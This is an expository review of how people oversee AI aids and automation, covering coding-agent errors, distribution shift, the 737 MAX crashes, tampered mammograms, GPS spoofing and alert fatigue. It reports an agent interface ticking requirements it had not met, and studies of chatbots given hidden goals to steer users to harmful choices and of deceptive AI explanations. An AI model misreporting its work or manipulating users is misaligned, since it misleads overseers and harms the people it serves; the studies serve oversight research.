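Two studies from 2026 compared people's confidence with their success at finding errors. Both involved AI agents, which complete multi-step tasks, so the person checks finished work instead of a recommendation.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a fault that the automatic checks caught in two, and had a silent fault that the checks missed in two. Participants knew that the checks covered only basic functions. In one of the silent-fault tasks, the code ignored refunds when it added up a customer's bill. Testing a charge with an equal refund would have revealed the fault, because the balance should have been zero.

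In the first round of three tasks, participants fixed 28% of the silent faults. After seeing their results, they fixed 51% in the second round. Their average confidence hardly changed, from 4.17 to 4.09 out of 5. When they missed a silent fault, they still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 79% of cases. Confidence was therefore almost useless for telling good work from bad, even as the same people got much better at the task.

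Participants went beyond the automatic checks in 65 of 71 tasks with a silent fault, but in only 35 did they produce evidence that could have exposed it. Rerunning the example that came with the task, or asking the agent to review its own code, can make someone feel thorough without testing the part that is wrong.

A visible failure seemed to make people more alert, but only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent faults that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. The second figure comes from only six people, so it is weak evidence. Still, the pattern contrasts with the lasting effect that Manzey and colleagues found. Their students had practised a fixed routine for checking each diagnosis, which may be easier to keep up than inventing a new test for every program.

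*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) found that a new interface raised users' confidence without clearly improving their judgement. Twelve employees of a large technology firm checked answers that an agent had found on the web, half of which were wrong. They used either a standard record of the agent's steps or the new interface, which also listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions, with links to the evidence.

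Participants judged 35 of 48 answers correctly with the standard record and 37 of 48 with the new interface. Their confidence rose from 4.17 to 4.60 on a seven-point scale. It rose most when they accepted a wrong answer, from 3.64 to 4.82. With so few people, these estimates are very uncertain, and the overall rise in confidence could be chance. Participants who correctly rejected a wrong answer did so faster with the new interface, taking about 230 seconds on average instead of 271.

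Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suggest that green ticks in the interface may have contributed to the misplaced confidence. The interface put a tick beside each requirement the agent judged it had met, including some it had not. The ticks looked like the results of an inspection, although they showed only the agent's own judgement.

### The cost of distrust

Distrust can reduce an operator's control over the outcome that she and her organization care about, even though she makes her own decisions. Suppose the doctor reads 88 of every 100 scans correctly on her own, while the aid gets 95 right. If she switches it off, she has full control over every reading, but seven more patients in 100 get a wrong one. Patients with bleeding may also wait longer, because the aid is no longer used to move them up the list. Lee and See give a real example from paper mills, where some operators rejected automated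 controllers and so undermined their potential benefits.

Distrust can also outlast its cause. Dalhousie University's *Most people don't trust automation* describes an experiment in which automation improved from 50% to 100% reliability over 300 trials, yet users' trust kept falling throughout. A unit that receives an unfinished aid in a hurry may therefore keep distrusting it after the developers have fixed it. Critics of fast onboarding mostly worry about overtrust, so they could easily miss this risk.

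An early failure needn't lead operators to abandon the aid. The students who saw one in Manzey and colleagues' experiment trusted the aid less and checked it more fully, but didn't spend significantly more time checking. *When Algorithms Err* found that the timing of an error mattered little when users had more control over how to use the algorithm's predictions. If a doctor can keep the aid's highlighting and ignore its probabilities, for example, one bad experience may not put her off the whole system.

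### What a trust rating is good for

*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) notes that most earlier research measured trust with a questionnaire at the end of an experiment. A feedback form on the last day of a course also measures trust only at the end, so the rating may depend on whether the aid happened to fail in the final exercise. Raees and Papangelis also point to recent evidence that trust ratings don't show whether people rely on AI appropriately. An organisation shouldn't use these ratings to certify that its operators can oversee an aid.

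Onboarding should not screen people out for their general attitudes to automation, because this can remove the better monitors. Lee and See cite an experiment in which people who scored high on a complacency questionnaire caught 53% of the failures of a consistently reliable system, while low scorers caught 19%.

Ratings can still help an instructor find people who may stop using the aid. A very low score is a reason to ask the operator what went wrong, because they may have noticed a real fault. Repeated ratings from the same person can also be useful. In the programming study, Dissanayake and colleagues found that when people rated their checking as more thorough than usual for them, they had generally spent longer on the task and were more likely to have caught the silent fault. Comparing ratings between people was much less informative.

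After a short course, it would probably be most useful to have operators rate the aid separately for situations in which the organisation already knows how reliable it is. The instructor could ask a doctor how many of 100 outputs she expects to be right for adults, for children and for blurred scans, then compare her answers with test results. If she expects 95 correct outputs for adults and 95 for four-year-olds, and the tests show 95 and 60, the instructor can correct her before her first shift. This would check her calibration, resolution and specificity, but not whether she acts on what she knows. Skitka's students knew that their aid could be wrong and followed it anyway.

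## Inputs unlike those the aid was built for

An instructor can tell a doctor how often the aid is right about children only if somebody has tested it on children, and often nobody has. *An autonomous agent for auditing and improving the reliability of clinical AI* (2025) notes that many published models come with only an overall score, measured on data much like the training data. Such a score can hide large drops in accuracy in real use or in particular groups of patients.

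### Why a model can be confident and wrong

Distribution shift is a difference between the data developers used to build and test a model and the data it receives in use. Chiang and Yin's *You'd Better Stop!* (2021) examines people's reliance on models under covariate shift, a type of distribution shift in which the mix of inputs changes but the right answer for each input stays the same. A hospital that began scanning more children would cause this kind of shift.

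A possible medical example comes from the University of Michigan, which used the Epic Sepsis Model to warn staff that a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 admission, because nurses reported too many of them. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* suggests that the new disease may have changed the mix of patients enough to make the model less accurate. It also notes that accurate alerts can overwhelm a ward too, and that over a quarter of hospitalised patients in the first wave needed transfer to intensive care or died. The nurses could see that something had changed, but they couldn't tell from the number of alerts alone whether the model had become less accurate or the patients were sicker.

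Suppose a targeting aid learned to recognise armoured vehicles from images of open desert, and an army then uses it in a snowy forest, where branches break up the outlines and crews have painted their vehicles white. An aid used only in simulations without weather, as in most of the Air Force's third sprint, could face unfamiliar inputs on its first stormy day.

The loss of accuracy can be severe. *How Far Has AI Come in Liver Fibrosis Staging?* (2026) compared AI systems that grade liver scarring from scans. It scored them by AUC, the chance that a system ranks a random patient with the condition above one without it, so guessing scores 50%. Across four versions of the task, the median system scored between 74% and 80% on familiar data and between 53% and 61% on shifted data. Two radiologists, with three and eight years' experience, also agreed less on the shifted scans. Their agreement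 on contrast-enhanced scans fell from 0.66 to 0.32, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. So the expert who has to catch the aid's mistakes may also be less reliable when the aid most needs checking.

A model's stated confidence may not fall along with its accuracy. Harris, Capiola and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating the Effects of Classification Model Error Type on Trust-relevant Criteria*, explain that traditional classifiers work on a closed-world assumption, which means that every input must belong to a category from the training data. Take a model that knows only cats and dogs. It gives each image a raw score for each animal, and many models turn these scores into a confidence with the formula:

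confidence in "dog" = e^(dog score) / (e^(dog score) + e^(cat score))

A clear photograph of a dog might score 5 for dog and 2 for cat, which gives a confidence of 95%. A squirrel might score −2 for dog and −5 for cat, because it doesn't look much like either. The confidence is still 95%, since the formula depends only on the difference between the scores, not on how low they are.

### How an operator could find out

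An operator can discover that the inputs have shifted by seeing that the situation has changed, knowing what the aid was built for, or receiving a warning from the system.

Operators need to know the job to notice that the inputs have changed, and some changes are too slow for anyone on a ward to notice. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes a sepsis model trained on data from patients admitted in 2008–2010. By 2017–2019, for every 100 intensive care patients, the model missed one more of the 11 with sepsis and gave false alarms for seven more of the 89 without it.

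Obvious changes can also be harmless. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, a 2025 study of automatic monitoring, found that two hospitals' switch to a more sensitive blood test for heart damage caused no detectable shift in the data. At another hospital, changes in how often two other blood tests were done did cause a detectable shift. A careful doctor might well have worried about the new test and ignored the changes in the other two.

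A short course is best at teaching operators the aid's limits. An instructor can tell doctors in a minute that the aid learned from adult scans and that they shouldn't use it on children. Such rules can also come from data. In *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding*, Mozannar, Lee and colleagues propose an algorithm that finds regions of the data where people should treat the AI differently, then describes each region in plain language for use in onboarding. This is promising, but rules that come from existing data can't describe a kind of case that the data don't contain.

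A course can only teach operators what an existing warning means and how often it fails, so it can't supply one that the engineers didn't build.

### What people do with a model on unfamiliar data

Liu, Lai and Tan (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, tested whether people could make up for a model's weakness on shifted data. In one task, online workers predicted whether a defendant would violate the terms of pretrial release, and in another, whether a defendant would reoffend within two years. The models for these tasks were trained only on defendants aged at least 25 or 26, and the shifted cases were younger. In a third task, people guessed someone's profession from a short biography, and the shifted biographies were shorter than any the model was trained on.

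Each task had 1,296 participants. They saw at most six training examples, then judged ten familiar cases and ten shifted ones. Three of the six experimental groups saw the model's predictions while they judged. The table gives the accuracy of the model alone and of people who had no help from it at any stage.

| Task | Model, familiar cases | Model, shifted cases | People, familiar cases | People, shifted cases |
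|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breaking release terms | 68.4% | 55.0% | 60.9% | 55.9% |
| Reoffending | 65.5% | 56.1% | 60.0% | 54.5% |
| Profession | 84.1% | 76.6% | 63.5% | 68.4% |

In the release task, people agreed with the model about ten percentage points less often on younger defendants, and they also agreed less with its wrong predictions. Liu and colleagues suggest that people recognised that the model was more likely to be wrong, but the drop in agreement is weak evidence that anyone detected unfamiliar inputs. People who never saw the model's predictions also matched them less often on younger defendants.

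The model's help didn't make people more accurate about defendants either, whether the cases were familiar or shifted. On younger defendants, people with the model did about as well as the model alone, but mainly because the model did much worse on these cases. Showing its predictions in the release task also made people agree with more of its mistakes on these cases.

With the biographies, by contrast, people agreed with the model slightly more often on the short ones, perhaps because they had too little text to feel sure of their own answers. This was reasonable, since the model was still right more often than they were. Seeing its predictions generally improved their accuracy on short biographies, although they still did worse than the model alone.

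So relying less on an aid is not always the right response to a shift in its inputs. An operator needs to know how far the aid's accuracy has fallen and how good her own judgement is on the same cases. The participants were online workers with a few minutes' training, and a judge or an experienced radiologist might do better.

Liu and colleagues let some participants change a defendant's details to see how the prediction would change. People in the two defendant tasks found the aid more useful with this feature, but the feature didn't reduce their agreement with wrong predictions.

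*Warnings and Endorsements* hypothesizes that people correct an AI's numerical forecasts by too similar an amount on ordinary and unusual cases. For example, if a planner always trims forecasts by 10%, her correction might suit a normal week but be far too small in a week unlike any in the training data.

### Automatic warnings and their costs

Engineers can build a detector that scores how unusual each input is and warns the operator when the score passes a threshold. The detector can miss an unfamiliar input or flag a familiar one.

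Suppose one scan in 100 comes from a child, and a detector flags 90% of children's scans and 5% of adults'. In 10,000 scans, it flags 90 of the 100 children and 495 of the 9,900 adults, so only about 15% of its flags are correct. Raising the threshold might reduce the false flags to 99, but the detector might then flag only 60 of the children.

Even a correct flag doesn't mean that the aid is wrong. Suppose the aid is right on 95% of adult scans, including those flagged by mistake, and on 60% of children's. With the lower threshold, a doctor who rejected all 585 flagged outputs would discard about 524 right ones along with 61 wrong ones. The flag is useful if she responds by reading the scan without the aid, but this also takes time on every false flag. The ten children whom the detector misses are a greater worry, because the aid would be wrong about four of them and a doctor who had come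 to rely on the flag would have less reason to look closely.

Warnings change what people decide. In *Reliable and Trustworthy Machine Learning for Health Using Dataset Shift Detection* (2021), participants saw a confidence score based on how well the input matched the model's data. A high score made them more willing to make a medical decision on a positive result, and a low score made them less willing. They also learned to recognise unfamiliar inputs for themselves, best with images and worst with data on body movement. An operator who reads radar tracks or sensor traces may therefore learn less from such a score than a radiologist would.

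Harris and colleagues, several of whom work at the Air Force Research Laboratory, studied how people respond to warnings about different kinds of error. They told 130 online participants that a model could classify cats and dogs but no other animals. In each of five rounds, participants had 18 seconds to check 15 images, five of which the model had got wrong. A yellow border marked all five as low confidence. The misclassified images showed cats and dogs for one group and animals the model had never learned, such as squirrels, for the other.

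People who saw the unfamiliar animals said they understood better how the model worked, and they made their corrections faster. But they corrected fewer errors, an average of 4.25 out of five compared with 4.57. Harris and colleagues suggest that these participants may have become complacent because the model marked every novel image correctly, though they say the difference is small and could be due to chance. For both groups, every error fell inside the yellow warning borders, so the experiment can't show what people do when a detector misses an error.

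Other detectors monitor the stream of cases instead of each case on its own. The system in *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts* compared data over a rolling 14-day window. That could reveal a slow decline that a nurse would miss, but it does not help with one unusual patient, such as a four-year-old.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two crashes show what can happen when software acts on a bad input and its operators don't know the software exists. The software, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), was conventional automation that followed fixed rules, and it was not a decision aid because it acted by itself. But the pilots, like users of a decision aid, had to recognise that the system was responding to something it couldn't handle.

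Boeing gave the 737 MAX larger engines than the previous model, and these tended to push the nose up when the angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air) was already high. MCAS countered this by moving the stabiliser, the horizontal surface at the tail, to bring the nose down. It activated only when the pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted.

Pilots who already flew the older 737 could move to the MAX after a short computer-based course on the differences, with no simulator session. Neither that course nor the pilots' manual explained MCAS. According to Flying magazine, Boeing left out MCAS training because it expected pilots to recognise a malfunction as runaway trim, a familiar fault in which the stabiliser moves when it shouldn't. The procedure for that fault includes using two cutout switches to disconnect the electric motor, then moving the stabiliser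 by hand.

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) used the preliminary accident reports to describe what happened next in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019). The aircraft had an angle-of-attack sensor on each side, but a high reading from one was enough to trigger MCAS. In both accidents, MCAS responded to a false reading from the left sensor. On Lion Air flight 610, on 29 October 2018, that sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right. On Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, on 10 March 2019, it read 74.5 degrees, about 59 degrees higher than the right.

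The same sensor fault set off other warnings. The captain's control column shook, as it does when an aircraft is about to stall, and alerts showed that the airspeed and altitude readings on the two sides differed. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS pushed the nose down for nine or ten seconds. The pilots could stop it with switches on the control wheel, but it started again five seconds after they released them.

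The Lion Air crew faced more than 20 of these movements in about six minutes. They countered nearly all of them, but did not fully counter the last few, and the aircraft crashed into the Java Sea, killing all 189 people on board. A different crew had flown the same aircraft, with the same fault, on the previous flight. After several movements, they noticed what the stabiliser was doing, and the captain used the cutout switches. He turned the system back on, saw the problem return, and switched it off for the rest of the flight, which landed safely.

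Pilots had more information by the time of the Ethiopian flight. On 7 November 2018 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US regulator, had ordered an addition to the flight manual that described the effects of a false sensor reading and instructed pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The Ethiopian crew discussed the switches and set them after the second movement, but the nose was still trimmed downwards, so they had to keep pulling on the column. AirlineRatings' *NTSB says MAX certification underestimated pilot experience* reports that the aircraft was going too fast for them to trim by hand and they turned the system back on. MCAS pushed the nose down again, and all 157 people on board died.

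Boeing had considered that MCAS might activate by mistake. It assumed that pilots would readily recognise the stabiliser's movement, act at once and follow the procedure they had memorised. It therefore classed the hazard as "major", a less severe rating than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Boeing also had pilots assess the fault in a simulator, but the test reproduced only the stabiliser's movement, without the false sensor reading, shaking column and disagreeing instruments that the airline crews faced at the same time. Boeing also expected pilots to recognise a continuous movement, but the real one kept stopping and restarting.

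Koenig and Krisher report in *Safety board* that Boeing maintained the pilots should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly and follow a long-standing procedure. The crew on the flight before the Lion Air crash did eventually find the right response, which gives Boeing's position some support. But the NTSB found that even this crew's response didn't match Boeing's assumptions. A safety case that needs immediate action from every crew is hard to defend if only one crew in three finds the right response, and only after several attempts. The NTSB stressed that its report did not analyse the pilots' actions, which it left to the accident investigations.

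### Training, design and disclosure

Pilots would have learned no more about MCAS from a 40-hour conversion course that left it out than they did from the short one. The people who wrote the course couldn't teach a limit that nobody had told them about, and the pilots didn't know there was a system to ask about. Boeing failed to disclose MCAS, though it knew the system existed and could have described it.

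Disclosure couldn't have warned pilots about everything, because Boeing hadn't examined how they would respond to MCAS and the other alerts together.

The design of MCAS made matters worse because the system acted on only one sensor's reading. The two sensors disagreed by 20 degrees in one accident and 59 in the other, so a simple comparison would have exposed the fault. Instead, the pilots had to work it out within minutes, while the control column was shaking.

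Training might still have helped. Crews who had practised this failure in a simulator would probably have connected the symptoms sooner, which mattered because each uncorrected movement made the aircraft harder to control. But it might not have helped much, since the Ethiopian crew found the right switches and still couldn't recover.

The NTSB's seven recommendations to the FAA were mostly about design and certification. The NTSB wanted Boeing and other airliner makers to consider every alert that could accompany a failure before assuming that pilots would respond correctly. The manufacturers could change the design, procedures or training where that assumption looked unsafe. The NTSB also asked for better methods of testing such assumptions, and for cockpit systems that show pilots which action to take first.

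When the FAA allowed the MAX to fly again in November 2020, it required both new software that compared the two sensors and pilot training in a full flight simulator, where pilots practised with MCAS and with a runaway stabiliser.

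## Deliberate manipulation of the aid or its user

The 737 MAX now compares its two angle-of-attack sensors. Comparing sensors is a good defence against faults, because two sensors rarely break in the same way at the same time, but it is a weaker defence against an attacker. For example, two satellite-navigation receivers on one aircraft can both pick up the same false signal and give the same wrong position.

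### How manipulation differs from ordinary error

An attacker can choose which cases go wrong. Suppose a doctor catches 80% of the head-scan aid's ordinary errors. Four-fifths of those errors are obvious, and she catches 95% of them. The rest are subtle, and she catches only 20%. An attacker who knows this will cause only subtle errors, so she will catch only 20% of them. A seeded test that measured her catch rate at 80% was accurate for the ordinary mix of errors, but the attacker has no reason to copy that mix.

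An attacker can also corrupt the evidence that the operator would use to check the aid. Zhou, Zuley and colleagues (2021), in *A machine and human reader study on AI diagnosis model safety*, describe two kinds of tampering with medical images. One kind changes an AI's answer without visibly changing the image. A radiologist may catch that quite easily, because the image contradicts the AI. The other kind adds or removes a tumour, so the image and the AI's answer agree. A doctor who ignores the aid and reads the scan carefully can then still reach the wrong conclusion.

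Whether the operator can notice an attack depends on what the attacker has changed. False inputs, such as an altered scan or a counterfeit satellite signal, can mislead both the aid and the operator.

If an attacker has altered the data or software behind the aid, the inputs are genuine and the screen looks normal. Suppose an altered head-scan aid misses a bleed on one extra scan in 1,000. Its accuracy falls from 95% to 94.9%, which no doctor would notice from experience. A doctor might still catch a missed bleed by reading the scan herself, but she would probably take it for an ordinary error and keep using the aid.

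An attacker can use misleading advice to target the user. The scan is genuine, but the recommendation or the reasons for it steer her towards a choice that serves somebody else. She can protect herself by going back to the scan if she has time and the advice hasn't already persuaded her.

### Tampered mammograms

Zhou and colleagues tested whether radiologists could recognise false inputs. They used AI to insert signs of cancer into normal mammograms and to remove them from mammograms of women with cancer, then ran the altered images through a diagnostic AI. The diagnostic AI had classified 363 of the original images correctly, but it misclassified the altered versions of 251 of them (69%), including 42 of the 44 from which signs of cancer had been removed.

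Five breast-imaging radiologists then labelled 436 images, half of them fake, as real, not real or unsure. Afterwards they studied 100 examples, each showing a genuine image, its fake version and the difference between them side by side. Nobody explained anything or answered questions. The radiologists then judged 440 new images, again half fake.

| Radiologist's experience | Fakes recognised before instruction | Fakes recognised after | Genuine images recognised before | Genuine images recognised after |
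|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 years | 29% | 30% | 94% | 85% |
| 13 years | 51% | 65% | 65% | 49% |
| 12 years | 35% | 51% | 100% | 97% |
| 7 years | 71% | 70% | 94% | 95% |
| Under 1 year | 44% | 27% | 61% | 65% |

Two radiologists recognised more fakes after the instruction, one recognised fewer, and two hardly changed. The radiologist with 13 years' experience recognised 14 percentage points more of the fakes but also wrongly rejected 16 points more of the genuine images. Her d′, which measures how well she could tell them apart, was about 0.4 both times, so the examples had mainly made her more suspicious. The radiologist with 12 years' experience became better at telling fakes from genuine images, since she recognised 16 points more of the fakes and wrongly rejected only three points more of the genuine images.

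The radiologists' experience didn't clearly predict how well they did, perhaps because knowing what cancer looks like doesn't help much when the fake looks like cancer too. Time spent didn't clearly help either, as the two who spent by far the longest on the images had the lowest overall accuracy.

The test was easier than hospital work in that the radiologists were looking for fakes and half the images were fake. In a hospital, tampering would be extremely rare, and people tend to miss rare targets. But the radiologists also saw images at reduced resolution, without the patient's history or earlier scans, which might make a doctor suspicious of a cancer that suddenly appears or vanishes between visits. The study didn't ask for diagnoses, so it can't show how many patients would have received a wrong one. Because it gave only five readers one brief, unguided lesson, it is weak evidence that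 better training wouldn't help, and Zhou and colleagues think such training is worth developing.

Even the best of the five would do poorly at screening mammograms for tampering. In a set of 10,000 with one fake, she would have a 71% chance of recognising the fake but would also reject about 600 genuine images. A security team that received 600 false reports for at most one real one would soon stop reading them.

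### False satellite signals in the cockpit

Airliners use satellite navigation, such as GPS, for position and time. Jamming drowns out the satellites' weak signals, while spoofing replaces them with counterfeit ones that make a receiver calculate a false position. *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026), from the airlines' trade association IATA, rates spoofing as the greater safety risk because crews find it harder to detect. Crews usually notice jamming at once because systems lose their signal, but during spoofing the cockpit may display a false position without any warning.

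Pilots often see signs that something is wrong. The Wall Street Journal (2024) described anonymised reports in which pilots mentioned clocks jumping to an earlier time, false warnings and misdirected flight paths. IATA also mentions abnormal differences between ground speed and airspeed. A short briefing can teach pilots these signs, and a pilot who knows them can work out what is happening.

The terrain warning system is a harder problem. It compares the aircraft's position with a stored map of the ground and calls "pull up" if it calculates that a collision is near. A false position makes it look up the wrong piece of ground. A false satellite altitude can also trigger a warning at cruising height, far above any mountain, which the crew can check against other instruments. The same fault can keep the system silent when there is a mountain ahead, and then the crew has no warning to check.

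*Report of the 2024 GPS Spoofing Workgroup* (2024), by OPSGROUP, an international membership group for people in flight operations, advises crews to switch off the forward-looking part of the terrain system at cruising altitude if their airline has approved the procedure. This is reasonable because there is no terrain to avoid at that height. But OPSGROUP warns that the system doesn't work correctly after spoofing, even once GPS returns, and IATA found that receivers often took more than 30 minutes to recover from interference. An aircraft could therefore leave the affected area and begin its descent, when it needs terrain warnings, while those warnings are still unreliable.

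OPSGROUP calls the number of false alerts "astounding" and sees "an increasing normalization of risk". AIN's *OpsGroup Releases GPS Spoofing Workgroup Report* (2024) reports that about 70% of nearly 2,000 crew members surveyed were highly concerned. In The Irish Times' *‘You can no longer fully trust your onboard systems.’* (2025), Coen George of the Dutch pilots' association says that pilots who get used to discounting fake warnings may dismiss a real one. These are experienced people's worries, not measurements of how often pilots dismiss real warnings. They are plausible, though, because a pilot who correctly ignores a false "pull up" at cruise is also practising ignoring that warning.

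Spoofing has become much more common. IATA (2026) counted 193% more spoofing reports in 2025 than in 2023, and 67% more jamming reports. Some of the rise could come from crews reporting more readily. IATA's automatic flight recordings, which do not depend on crew reports, show GPS losses rising from 39.9 per 1,000 flights in 2023 to a provisional 57.1 in 2025, with most of the increase in 2024. However, losing a signal is different from receiving a false one, and IATA is still developing a way to identify spoofing in the recordings.

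Many spoofed flights probably never lead to a report. EconoTimes' *GPS Interference Raises Civilian Flight Risks as Spectrum Contest Grows* cites a regional safety report by ICAO, the UN's aviation agency, which counted 10,497 spoofing reports in the 21 months to September 2024. The article also cites a workgroup's estimate that about 41,000 flights encountered spoofing in one month that summer. The two figures cover different areas, and they don't show whether crews failed to notice the spoofing or noticed it and didn't report it.

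All this has caused less harm than one might expect. Safety officials told The Wall Street Journal in 2024 that spoofing had disrupted some flights without posing major safety risks. EASA's *GNSS Jamming and Spoofing* (2026), from the EU's aviation regulator, stresses that an affected aircraft remains fully controllable. Airline crews also have other instruments, air traffic controllers and a second pilot to help them.

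But noticing the problem may not be enough for a crew with fewer alternatives. *When GPS Fails* (Godlewski, 2026) describes a fatal air ambulance crash in dark, mountainous country in New Mexico after military jamming had cut off GPS. Crews recognise jamming more easily than other interference. Investigators had so far published only a preliminary report on the crash.

### Misleading reasons and hidden goals

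Researchers have tested misleading advice mostly on the general public. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, asked 589 people in the United States to rate 20 news headlines from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). An AI then labeled each headline true or false, and participants could change their rating. About half of the labels were wrong. One group saw only the labels, while the other also saw a reason for each, written by GPT-3, an early language model.

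A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a reason increased these effects by 0.32 and 0.72 points, or somewhat over 40% each. Explanations can also make people accept an aid's ordinary mistakes, but here the researchers had selected the reasons for their quality, as an attacker might.

Misleading reasons also changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. Danry and colleagues suggest that novelty and emotion may explain this. Part of the difference could come from the scale, since someone who first rates a true headline 4 can move only one point towards the truth but three points away from it.

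People were less convinced by a false headline's explanation when it didn't logically support the verdict. Trainers could therefore teach operators to check the logic of an explanation, although an attacker can presumably write a valid argument from a false premise. Scoring well on a test of reflective thinking gave no clear protection. In an earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) also found that people who rated themselves as more knowledgeable about a false headline believed it slightly more after reading a misleading explanation.

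In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025), 233 people discussed hypothetical purchases or personal conflicts with a chatbot. Each scenario had one good option and three harmful ones. One group had a neutral chatbot that tried to help them. A second group's chatbot had a hidden goal of steering them towards a harmful option, and a third group's had the same sort of goal plus a set of established psychological tactics.

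When the chatbot had only the hidden goal, people switched to a harmful option in 61.4% of the financial cases, compared with 28.3% when it was neutral. In the emotional cases, the figures were 42.3% and 12.8%. Cohen's h, a standard measure of the gap between two proportions, was 0.68 for both types of case, which is between the conventional values for a medium effect (0.5) and a large one (0.8). The paper's abstract gives slightly different financial percentages, but only the ones here match that effect size.

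The psychological tactics didn't make the chatbot more effective, but they may have made its influence easier to notice. In the financial scenarios, 28.9% of people whose chatbot used these tactics mentioned signs of hidden influence, compared with 13.2% of those whose chatbot had only a hidden goal and none of those with the neutral chatbot. In the emotional scenarios, under 10% of either manipulated group did. The researchers hadn't asked about ulterior motives, so more people may have been suspicious. At least three-quarters of every manipulated group still found their chatbot helpful. An organisation that asks its staff whether they find an aid helpful shouldn't expect the answers to reveal manipulation.

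Professionals probably wouldn't show effects of the same size. The participants were judging headlines they may have known nothing about or making choices with no real consequences. A radiologist has a scan in front of her, years of training and a patient who will suffer if she is wrong. In the aneurysm study, an aid's false findings swayed trainees but not neuroradiologists. Participants' ratings of their own knowledge about a headline are also a poor measure of that kind of expertise.

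The direction of the effects is more likely to carry over to professionals, at least where they can't check the advice. A battle manager who doesn't know cyber operations and receives a well-argued recommendation about one is in much the same position as someone reading an unfamiliar headline. An attacker who targets professionals can also use their vocabulary and exploit their habits, which neither experiment tested.

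### What helps, and whose job it is

Independent sensors help if the attacker can't interfere with them all. Hytten's *GPS spoofing*, written for Norway's aviation authority, repeats the OPSGROUP workgroup's advice to keep other navigation sources, such as inertial systems, which track an aircraft's movements without any outside signal. But some aircraft blend GPS into the inertial position, and OPSGROUP tells crews to deselect that mode if they have it, because the false signal can otherwise corrupt the instrument they would use to detect it. Engineers decide whether an aircraft has a separate source, but the pilot has to know which one it is and check it.

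The same caution applies to asking a second person. IATA recommends that crews check their position with air traffic control before they try to fix the problem. This works well if the controller has radar, but if her screen relies on the position the aircraft broadcasts, she will see the same false position as the pilots. In a hospital, a colleague who opens the same altered file will see the same alteration, but calling the department that made the scan could lead to the original.

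Provenance checks show where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it since. Software can run them on every scan before a doctor opens it, for example by verifying a digital seal that the scanner applied. The doctor only has to heed a failed check. These checks can't detect tampering that happened before the seal was applied, and they don't measure whether the aid's advice is any good. Researchers are also working on automatic tampering detectors for images without such a seal. *Comparing Detection Schemes for Adversarial Images against Deep Learning Models* examines these detectors for cancer imaging.

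Rehearsed procedures depend most on the operator. IATA suggests that airlines consider simulator sessions on interference, and wants crews to know how to return to radio beacons, inertial navigation or a controller's directions. Rehearsal can help a crew act quickly once it suspects interference, but it helps less when the crew has no reason to suspect it.

There is a strong argument for making security staff and system designers mainly responsible for detection, because they can use evidence that an individual operator doesn't see. A monitoring centre can see 50 aircraft reporting impossible positions over the same stretch of sea, when a pilot might notice only a strange clock. Software can compare every scan file with the scanner's records, which could expose a fake that convinces a doctor. Attackers can also change their methods faster than an organisation can retrain its staff, and an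 operator with a full day's work can't treat every normal-looking screen as a possible trick.

IATA recommends that air traffic systems monitor the quality of the position data that aircraft broadcast and alert controllers when it deteriorates. It also recommends that ground systems compare each aircraft's pressure altitude, which doesn't depend on satellites, with the minimum safe altitude for the area. A controller could then warn a crew descending towards a hill even if the crew had noticed nothing and the aircraft's terrain system had given no warning.

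The weakness of the argument is that those systems are often missing. *GAO Flags FAA Jamming, Spoofing Gaps* (Ryan, 2026) reports that the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies, found that the FAA does not continuously monitor aviation communications for jamming and spoofing. GAO's *Air Travel Communications Threatened by Spoofing and Jamming Concerns* reports that such attacks have already delayed flights and put safety at risk. Until that monitoring exists, a sceptical pilot may be the only means of detecting an attack on board. Even better monitoring would need her reports, because she may be the first to see an attack that no engineer has thought of.

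If the organisation detects most attacks itself, the operator has less to do. She has to recognise the few signs that usually accompany an attack, respond to an official alarm, work without the aid and report what she saw. Someone who already knows how to work without the aid could learn much of this in a course of a few hours, so fast onboarding is easier to defend than if operators had to spot a well-made fake by eye. The organisation must also let her stop using the aid on suspicion alone and have someone on duty day and night who can investigate her report.

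## Alert fatigue and loss of skill after months of use

An operator who responds to every alarm and works well without the aid in her first week may do both less well a year later. Frequent false alarms can lead to alert fatigue, and months of relying on the aid can weaken the skill she needs to check it or work without it. A test at the end of a short course comes too early to measure either change.

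### Why most alerts can be false

The share of alerts that are true depends on the base rate, sensitivity and specificity. The base rate is the share of patients who have the condition. Sensitivity here means the share of those patients whom the aid flags, not the operator's d′. Specificity is the share of patients without the condition whom the aid does not flag.

share of alerts that are true = (base rate × sensitivity) / [base rate × sensitivity + (1 − base rate) × (1 − specificity)]

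Suppose 2% of patients have the condition, and the aid's sensitivity and specificity are both 90%. Of 10,000 patients, 200 have the condition, and the aid flags 180 of them. It also flags 980 of the 9,800 who don't, so only 180 of its 1,160 alerts, or about 16%, are true.

Raising the sensitivity to 99% would hardly help, as only 17% of alerts would then be true. Raising the specificity to 99% instead would bring the share to 65%. Developers can usually reduce false alerts by raising the threshold, but the aid then misses more patients.

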